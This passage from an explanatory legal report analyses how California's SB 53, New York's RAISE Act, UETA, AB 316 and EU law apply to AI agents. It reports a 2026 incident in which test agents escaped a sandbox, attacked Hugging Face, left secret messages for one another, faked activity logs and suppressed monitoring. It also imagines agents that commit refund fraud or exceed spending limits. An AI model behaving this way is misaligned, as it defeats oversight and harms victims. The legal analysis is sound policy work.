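- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The parts about unsupervised conduct and evading control fit agents well. An agent with access to a payment service could steal money itself, rather than just explain how to defraud a bank, as a chatbot might. Comparing the conduct with a human's means the state does not have to argue that software can commit a crime. The reference to the user also matters, because a customer may be unable to stop an agent that the model's developer could still stop.

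New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison of the two laws.

### What developers must do

SB 53 imposes four main duties related to these risks:

- A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
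- A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
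- A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Morrison Foerster explains that New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, and IRMI describes a similar duty to summarise risks from internal use. The largest difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours.

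According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law does slightly more than that, because a large developer must also comply with its own framework. Suppose the developer of Osprey, the hypothetical frontier model, promises in its framework to keep agents off the internet during testing. If it breaks that promise, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if nobody is hurt.

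The developer could also drop the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

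### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses. The table applies them to the July 2026 attack, assuming at least one of the models involved was a frontier model.

| Clause | What it covers | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Not met, because there were no known injuries |
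| 2 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Not met on the known facts. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, but the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| 3 | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Not met. OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
| 4 | A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

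Clause 4 is the only one that requires no actual harm. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, their report describes agents leaving one another secret messages and faking parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The faked logs are good evidence of deception if the agents meant them to mislead OpenAI's monitors.

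The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in clause 4 and applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. That wording is narrower than KQED suggests when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack. It turned off their safety filters for that purpose, but it did not ask them to escape or falsify records.

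It is harder to tell whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents exploited an unknown flaw, moved through OpenAI's network and broke into another company's servers. Agents that can do this and hide it might also attack a hospital or a bank. But these agents were looking for answers to a test, and an attack on one platform does not show that a billion-dollar loss has become much more likely. The argument for reporting is reasonable, but clause 4 does not specify how to measure an increase in risk, so a developer could decide in good faith not to report.

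California officials decided that the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". After METR and Redwood Research published their findings later that month, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that AI companies do not have to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53. In the remarks Mission Local quoted, neither Snow nor the spokesperson explained why clause 4 did not apply.

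A later disclosure may fit clause 4 better. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If these agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, though the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of incident reports that omits company names.

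### What changes in New York in 2027

The RAISE Act probably defines a critical safety incident as California does, since the two laws align closely. If so, a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would raise the same dispute over clause 4. New York's shorter reporting deadline would matter only if the developer had to report the incident.

Where a report is due, the length of the deadline could make a significant difference. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. A 15-day deadline would probably not have sped up that disclosure. A 72-hour deadline might have forced OpenAI to inform officials before the public, depending on when it connected the attack to its own test.

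*Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a New York State Senate release from the bill's sponsor, says New York's law also expands access to the reports and requires an annual report on AI safety. The new office in the Department of Financial Services has the power to implement the Act, and could use it to explain what evidence demonstrates an increased catastrophic risk. A rule that treated a successful escape combined with falsified logs as such evidence would remove much of the doubt about a case like Hugging Face.

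### How the states have responded

Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

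Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, the same facts might support a claim under SB 53.

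OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Others have turned to more general laws. In November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued five AI companies over similar incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute as Bonta's suit. A coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, among others, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

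As of 5 December 2026, California does not appear to have sought a penalty from anyone under SB 53. The first public accusation came long before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a model release, and that OpenAI denied it. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

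The attack has increased support for a stronger law. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Governor Newsom's September order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

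Only legislators can lower the threshold of harm for a critical safety incident under SB 53, although Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the definition of such an incident. The Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's, but it cannot lower the threshold.

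### Internal use and the contrast with the EU

California's law is clearer than the EU's about unreleased models. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and a critical safety incident under the law can occur before release.

Developers may still leave tests out of their summaries of internal risk. SB 53 does not define "internal use", and its definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use separately. A developer could therefore argue that a hacking test is development rather than use, and leave it out. The state would have a stronger claim to information about agents that write code for the company's own staff.

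The EU requires more once its rules apply. Providers must mitigate systemic risks, whereas SB 53 lets a large developer set most of its own standards. The EU's code of practice also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, with no minimum financial loss. OpenAI therefore had good reason to report the Hugging Face attack to the EU, while officials in California, its home state, considered a report unnecessary.

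### An agent that causes many small losses

Suppose a software company builds a shopping agent on Osprey. The agent learns to save its users money by falsely telling shops that parcels never arrived. No person reviews the claims. Over six months it obtains 25 million refunds of $50 each, or $1.25 billion.

A human who did this would be committing theft by false pretense, so the agent's conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk. The total loss is also large enough, but it must arise from "a single incident", and it is unclear whether 25 million refunds from thousands of shops count as one.

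The attorney general could argue that they do, because one model's behaviour caused them all. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer could answer that the word "single" would mean little if the state could add up separate losses over six months. The developer probably has the better argument. If the refunds came to $250 million, the loss would be too small on either reading.

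An honest mistake would be even harder to cover. If the agent ordered everything twice because it misread confirmation emails, its conduct would not resemble theft. However large the loss, that conduct would fit none of the three categories unless the agent had also evaded somebody's control.

The law is much stricter about physical harm. Under clause 3, developers must report even one injury if a loss of control caused it. Many office and shopping agents are more likely to lose people's money or data than to injure them, so developers may have to report few of these agents' failures.

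### An agent from a company that trains no frontier model

The software company that built the shopping agent is not a frontier developer, so it does not have to publish a framework or report incidents. Osprey's developer must report a critical safety incident involving its model, but only after discovering it. The software company holds the agent's logs and may be the only one able to see the pattern of false claims. It can file a report voluntarily, since SB 53 lets any member of the public do so.

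Osprey's developer could also blame the software around the model. SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This would protect the developer if a fault in the shopping agent's code submitted one genuine refund request a thousand times, but it should not if Osprey falsely claimed that parcels were missing.

If the software company had used Kestrel, the hypothetical model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, nobody would have to report the incident. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Its whistleblower provisions are broader because their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model. A safety employee at Kestrel's developer could therefore be protected when warning the attorney general about Kestrel, as long as another model made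 the company a frontier developer.

California's legislators acknowledged this limit in the findings at the start of SB 53. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

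## Laws that do not depend on model categories

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents raise questions in contract, tort and agency law as well as under the AI Act. Some laws already apply to agents, regardless of the model they run on or the use their vendors state. Four such laws are a 1999 model law on electronic contracts, a 2025 California statute on harm caused by AI, the EU's revised product liability rules and its data protection law. Each applies when a particular event occurs, such as a purchase or an injury, so a company cannot avoid it by choosing a model below a computing threshold.

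| Law | When it applies | What brings an agent under it | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Written in 1999, since adopted by nearly every US state | It makes a deal without a person reviewing each step | The person who uses it |
| California's AB 316 | Since 1 January 2026 | Somebody sues over harm that AI allegedly caused | Whoever developed, modified or used it, if the claimant proves the rest of the case |
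| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | To products marketed after 9 December 2026 | It is defective and injures someone or damages private property or data | Mainly the manufacturer |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Since May 2018 | It processes personal data | Mainly the organisation that decides why and how to process the data |

### Contracts made by an electronic agent

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999), gives electronic records and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones. Every state except New York has adopted it, some with changes, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021).

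UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. The drafters were thinking of software such as a carmaker's stock system, which orders parts when supplies run low. But they wrote in their comments that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

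Suppose a man in Ohio asks a shopping agent to buy a toner cartridge for his printer and spend no more than $80. The agent orders a cartridge that fits a different printer, and the shop's software accepts the order. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), two programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of what the programs did. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 attributes the order to the man, as if he had typed it himself, so he is probably bound by the purchase. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also takes the view that UETA suggests agents can make valid purchases for consumers.

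Whether the man can cancel depends partly on who made the mistake. UETA lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This could help the man if he mistyped his printer's model number into a shopping agent run by the shop. The shop could prevent such claims by showing him a confirmation screen.

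The rule does not help him if his own agent misread the correct number. The drafters called this a "system error" and generally left it to the ordinary law of mistake, under which one party's mistake is rarely enough to undo a contract. The man's case would be much stronger if the shop had reason to know of the mistake, as it might with an order for 400 cartridges, but an order for one ordinary cartridge looks normal. A court could also decide that he accepted the risk when he let the agent buy without checking.

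UETA is even less clear about authority. Suppose the agent finds the right cartridge but pays $140. If a human employee had exceeded the $80 limit, the shop could normally hold the man to the purchase only if the employee had appeared to have his permission. UETA's drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. That suggests the man must pay, but the drafters assumed a program that stays within preset instructions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) asks whether a deal is binding when an agent fills gaps in its instructions and exceeds its authority.

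*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a clearer rule from a United Nations model law on automated contracting. Under that rule, the user is responsible unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The man would then owe $140 unless something about the order should have alerted the shop.

He may also dispute the payment with his bank, but UETA does not cover bank payments. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* finds that Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, gives no clear answer when an agent buys the wrong item or quantity. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises providers and merchants to define spending limits precisely, record what the customer authorised, and have the agent ask before making unusual purchases.

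### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers harm of any kind. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute defines AI much as the EU does and has no computing threshold or list of uses. Maggy Krell, the bill's author, expects it to hold up as the technology evolves (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

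Suppose a landlord near Lake Tahoe uses an agent to control the heating in a block of flats and tells it to cut the bill. In January the agent turns off the heating in a flat while the tenant is away. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins $12,000 worth of the tenant's belongings. Under AB 316, the landlord cannot defend itself by saying that the agent alone decided to turn off the heating.

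The tenant still has to prove that the landlord was careless, that this carelessness caused the flood, and what the damage cost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The tenant could argue, for example, that the landlord was careless because it set no minimum temperature.

The landlord may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. According to AGORA, these include the comparative fault of others, so the landlord could blame the agent's vendor if an update had removed the minimum temperature.

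The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Its main weakness is that defendants can still make much of the banned argument by disputing foreseeability. Though barred from arguing that the agent acted alone, the landlord can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works.

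That argument would probably fail here, because courts tend to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and frozen pipes are a familiar result of turning off the heating in winter. The argument would be stronger if an agent caused a new kind of harm, as OpenAI might say happened in the 2026 incidents.

### When a product leaves its maker's control

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a claimant must prove damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive expressly covers software, including software that runs on the maker's servers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so nobody could have used it against an agent's maker by 5 December.

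Product law has traditionally judged a product by its condition when the maker released it. A kettle's maker, for example, is not liable for a fault that somebody introduces later. An agent may change much more than a kettle after its sale, through updates, new tools or the notes it keeps.

Under the directive, a vendor cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so it can last for years after the sale.

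If the landlord's flats are in Austria and the vendor sends an update that makes the heating agent ignore frost warnings, the vendor is liable to the tenant even if the original version was safe. The vendor would probably also be liable if the agent had learned from months of use not to heat empty flats. Courts must take a product's ability to keep learning into account, and the preamble makes a manufacturer liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

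The vendor has a better defence if it can no longer update the agent and the landlord connects new thermometers that report in Fahrenheit. The agent then reads 40°F as 40°C and turns off the heating. Since the vendor did not choose or approve the thermometers, it could argue that the defect arose outside its control. A company that substantially modifies a product in this way and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. The landlord may not count as one if it only changed the agent for its own use. The tenant would then have to rely on national negligence or contract law.

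An agent is harder to classify when its vendor can still update the model but does not control the customer's tools. The tenant could argue that the vendor should have sent an update that checked for implausible temperatures. Courts will have to decide how far a vendor's responsibility extends to tools it has never seen.

The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the vendor to disclose what it knows, and must presume a defect if the vendor does not comply. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But the directive covers only death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work at all. It therefore covers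 damage to the tenant's furniture but not the deletion of a company's customer database.

### Spain's data protection guidance

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly all processing of personal data by organisations in the EU. The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides the purposes and means of the processing. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, treats an agent as one of those means. The authority could therefore explain how existing duties apply to agents without asking legislators for a new category or power.

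Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published its guide to agentic AI on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), thirteen months after OpenAI released Operator. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* notes that the UK's regulator had already published a similar analysis.

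If the accountancy practice with the office assistant were in Madrid, these would be some of the AEPD's main instructions to it:

- Decide how much the assistant may do alone for each kind of work, and document the reasons.
- Give it only the data it needs. To find out whether an employee is on a guest list, for example, it could ask the organiser and leave the full list alone.
- Consider separating its memory by task, client and user, and set deletion dates. People must be able to have their data corrected or erased, including in the memory.
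- Identify each outside service that receives personal data and its legal role.
- Define which actions need a person's approval first, especially irreversible ones such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments.

The person who approves an action must have the authority to change the outcome, the skill and information to assess it, and enough time for each decision.

The guide also recommends a "Rule of 2", which comes from cybersecurity. Without human supervision, an agent should do at most two of three things: process uncontrolled input, have access to sensitive information and act automatically. The office assistant does all three if it reads incoming mail, can open clients' tax files and replies by itself. An attacker could then email it an instruction to send back somebody's tax return. The practice could prevent this by requiring a person to approve each reply.

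Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The AEPD notes that many agents make no such decisions, but it still expects controllers to manage the risks of other automated actions, such as emailing personal data.

The guide creates no new duties and does not bind courts. But the AEPD, which wrote it, also enforces the GDPR, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the practice gave its assistant unrestricted access to every client's file, the AEPD could treat this as a breach of the existing duty to build data protection into a system's design.

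Data protection authorities can act quickly on new technology. Reed and colleagues recount that Italy's authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its launch. The AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after that launch. When the Dutch tax authority defended a discriminatory fraud-scoring system by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate, the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument. AB 316 bans much the same defense.

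Neither case involved an agent. The GDPR protects only personal data, so it would not apply to an agent that wiped a factory's machine settings.

### Regulating conduct instead of categories

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that rules built on processes and standards, like those in the AI Act, cover too much, because they impose fixed procedures that may not suit the risks of a particular deployment, and too little, because they miss risks that nobody anticipated in 2024. A regulator can also confirm that a company ran its tests and completed its documents without learning whether the product became safer.

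The criticism that these rules cover too little has more support than the criticism that they cover too much. Coding agents that delete databases fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list, and some of the strongest models fall below California's computing threshold. As an example of covering too much, the paper contrasts credit scoring with content moderation, for which the same requirement might be inappropriate. This example is weaker because content moderation is not on the high-risk list, and the Act often allows measures in proportion to the risk for listed uses.

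Rules on conduct avoid both problems in principle. Legislators can write a law against careless heating without predicting that agents will control thermostats, and the law is easy to comply with if the agent is harmless.

The usual objection to such rules is that they act after the harm and give developers little guidance beforehand. A court hears the tenant's case only after the furniture is ruined. AB 316 does not specify what minimum temperature the vendor should set, and UETA does not specify when a shopping agent must check with its user. Compensation also works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay for more damage than its assets and insurance cover.

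Liability can discourage companies from monitoring their agents. Reed and colleagues warn that good records give regulators evidence against the company that keeps them, so some companies will prefer not to know what their agents do. The Product Liability Directive's presumptions reduce the advantage of not knowing, because a vendor that cannot explain its product may lose the case.

The GDPR shows that rules on conduct can also work in advance. Controllers must assess risks before they start, and an authority can stop unlawful processing before anyone loses money. But controllers want to know how much they must do to comply, and regulators answer with guidance. Reed and colleagues find that this turns a duty to achieve a result into something closer to due diligence, because companies that follow the guidance can expect lenient treatment. The AEPD warns against piling up safeguards without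 evidence that they work, yet its guide lists dozens of them. A cautious company could easily turn it into the kind of checklist that the paper criticises in the AI Act.

Reed and colleagues would keep the existing forms of regulation but change how regulators use them. Regulators now oversee mainly after the fact, and the proposal is for them to monitor agents in operation, almost certainly with the help of other AI systems. Reed and colleagues would also extend duties to the companies that supply the technology, which may know of risks that the user cannot see.

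Where no better measure exists, they suggest requiring an agent to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This would give the heating agent's vendor some guidance before the sale, because a competent caretaker would not turn off the heating during a frost. It would be less useful to the developer of the underlying model, who may not know that anyone will use the model to control heating in flats.
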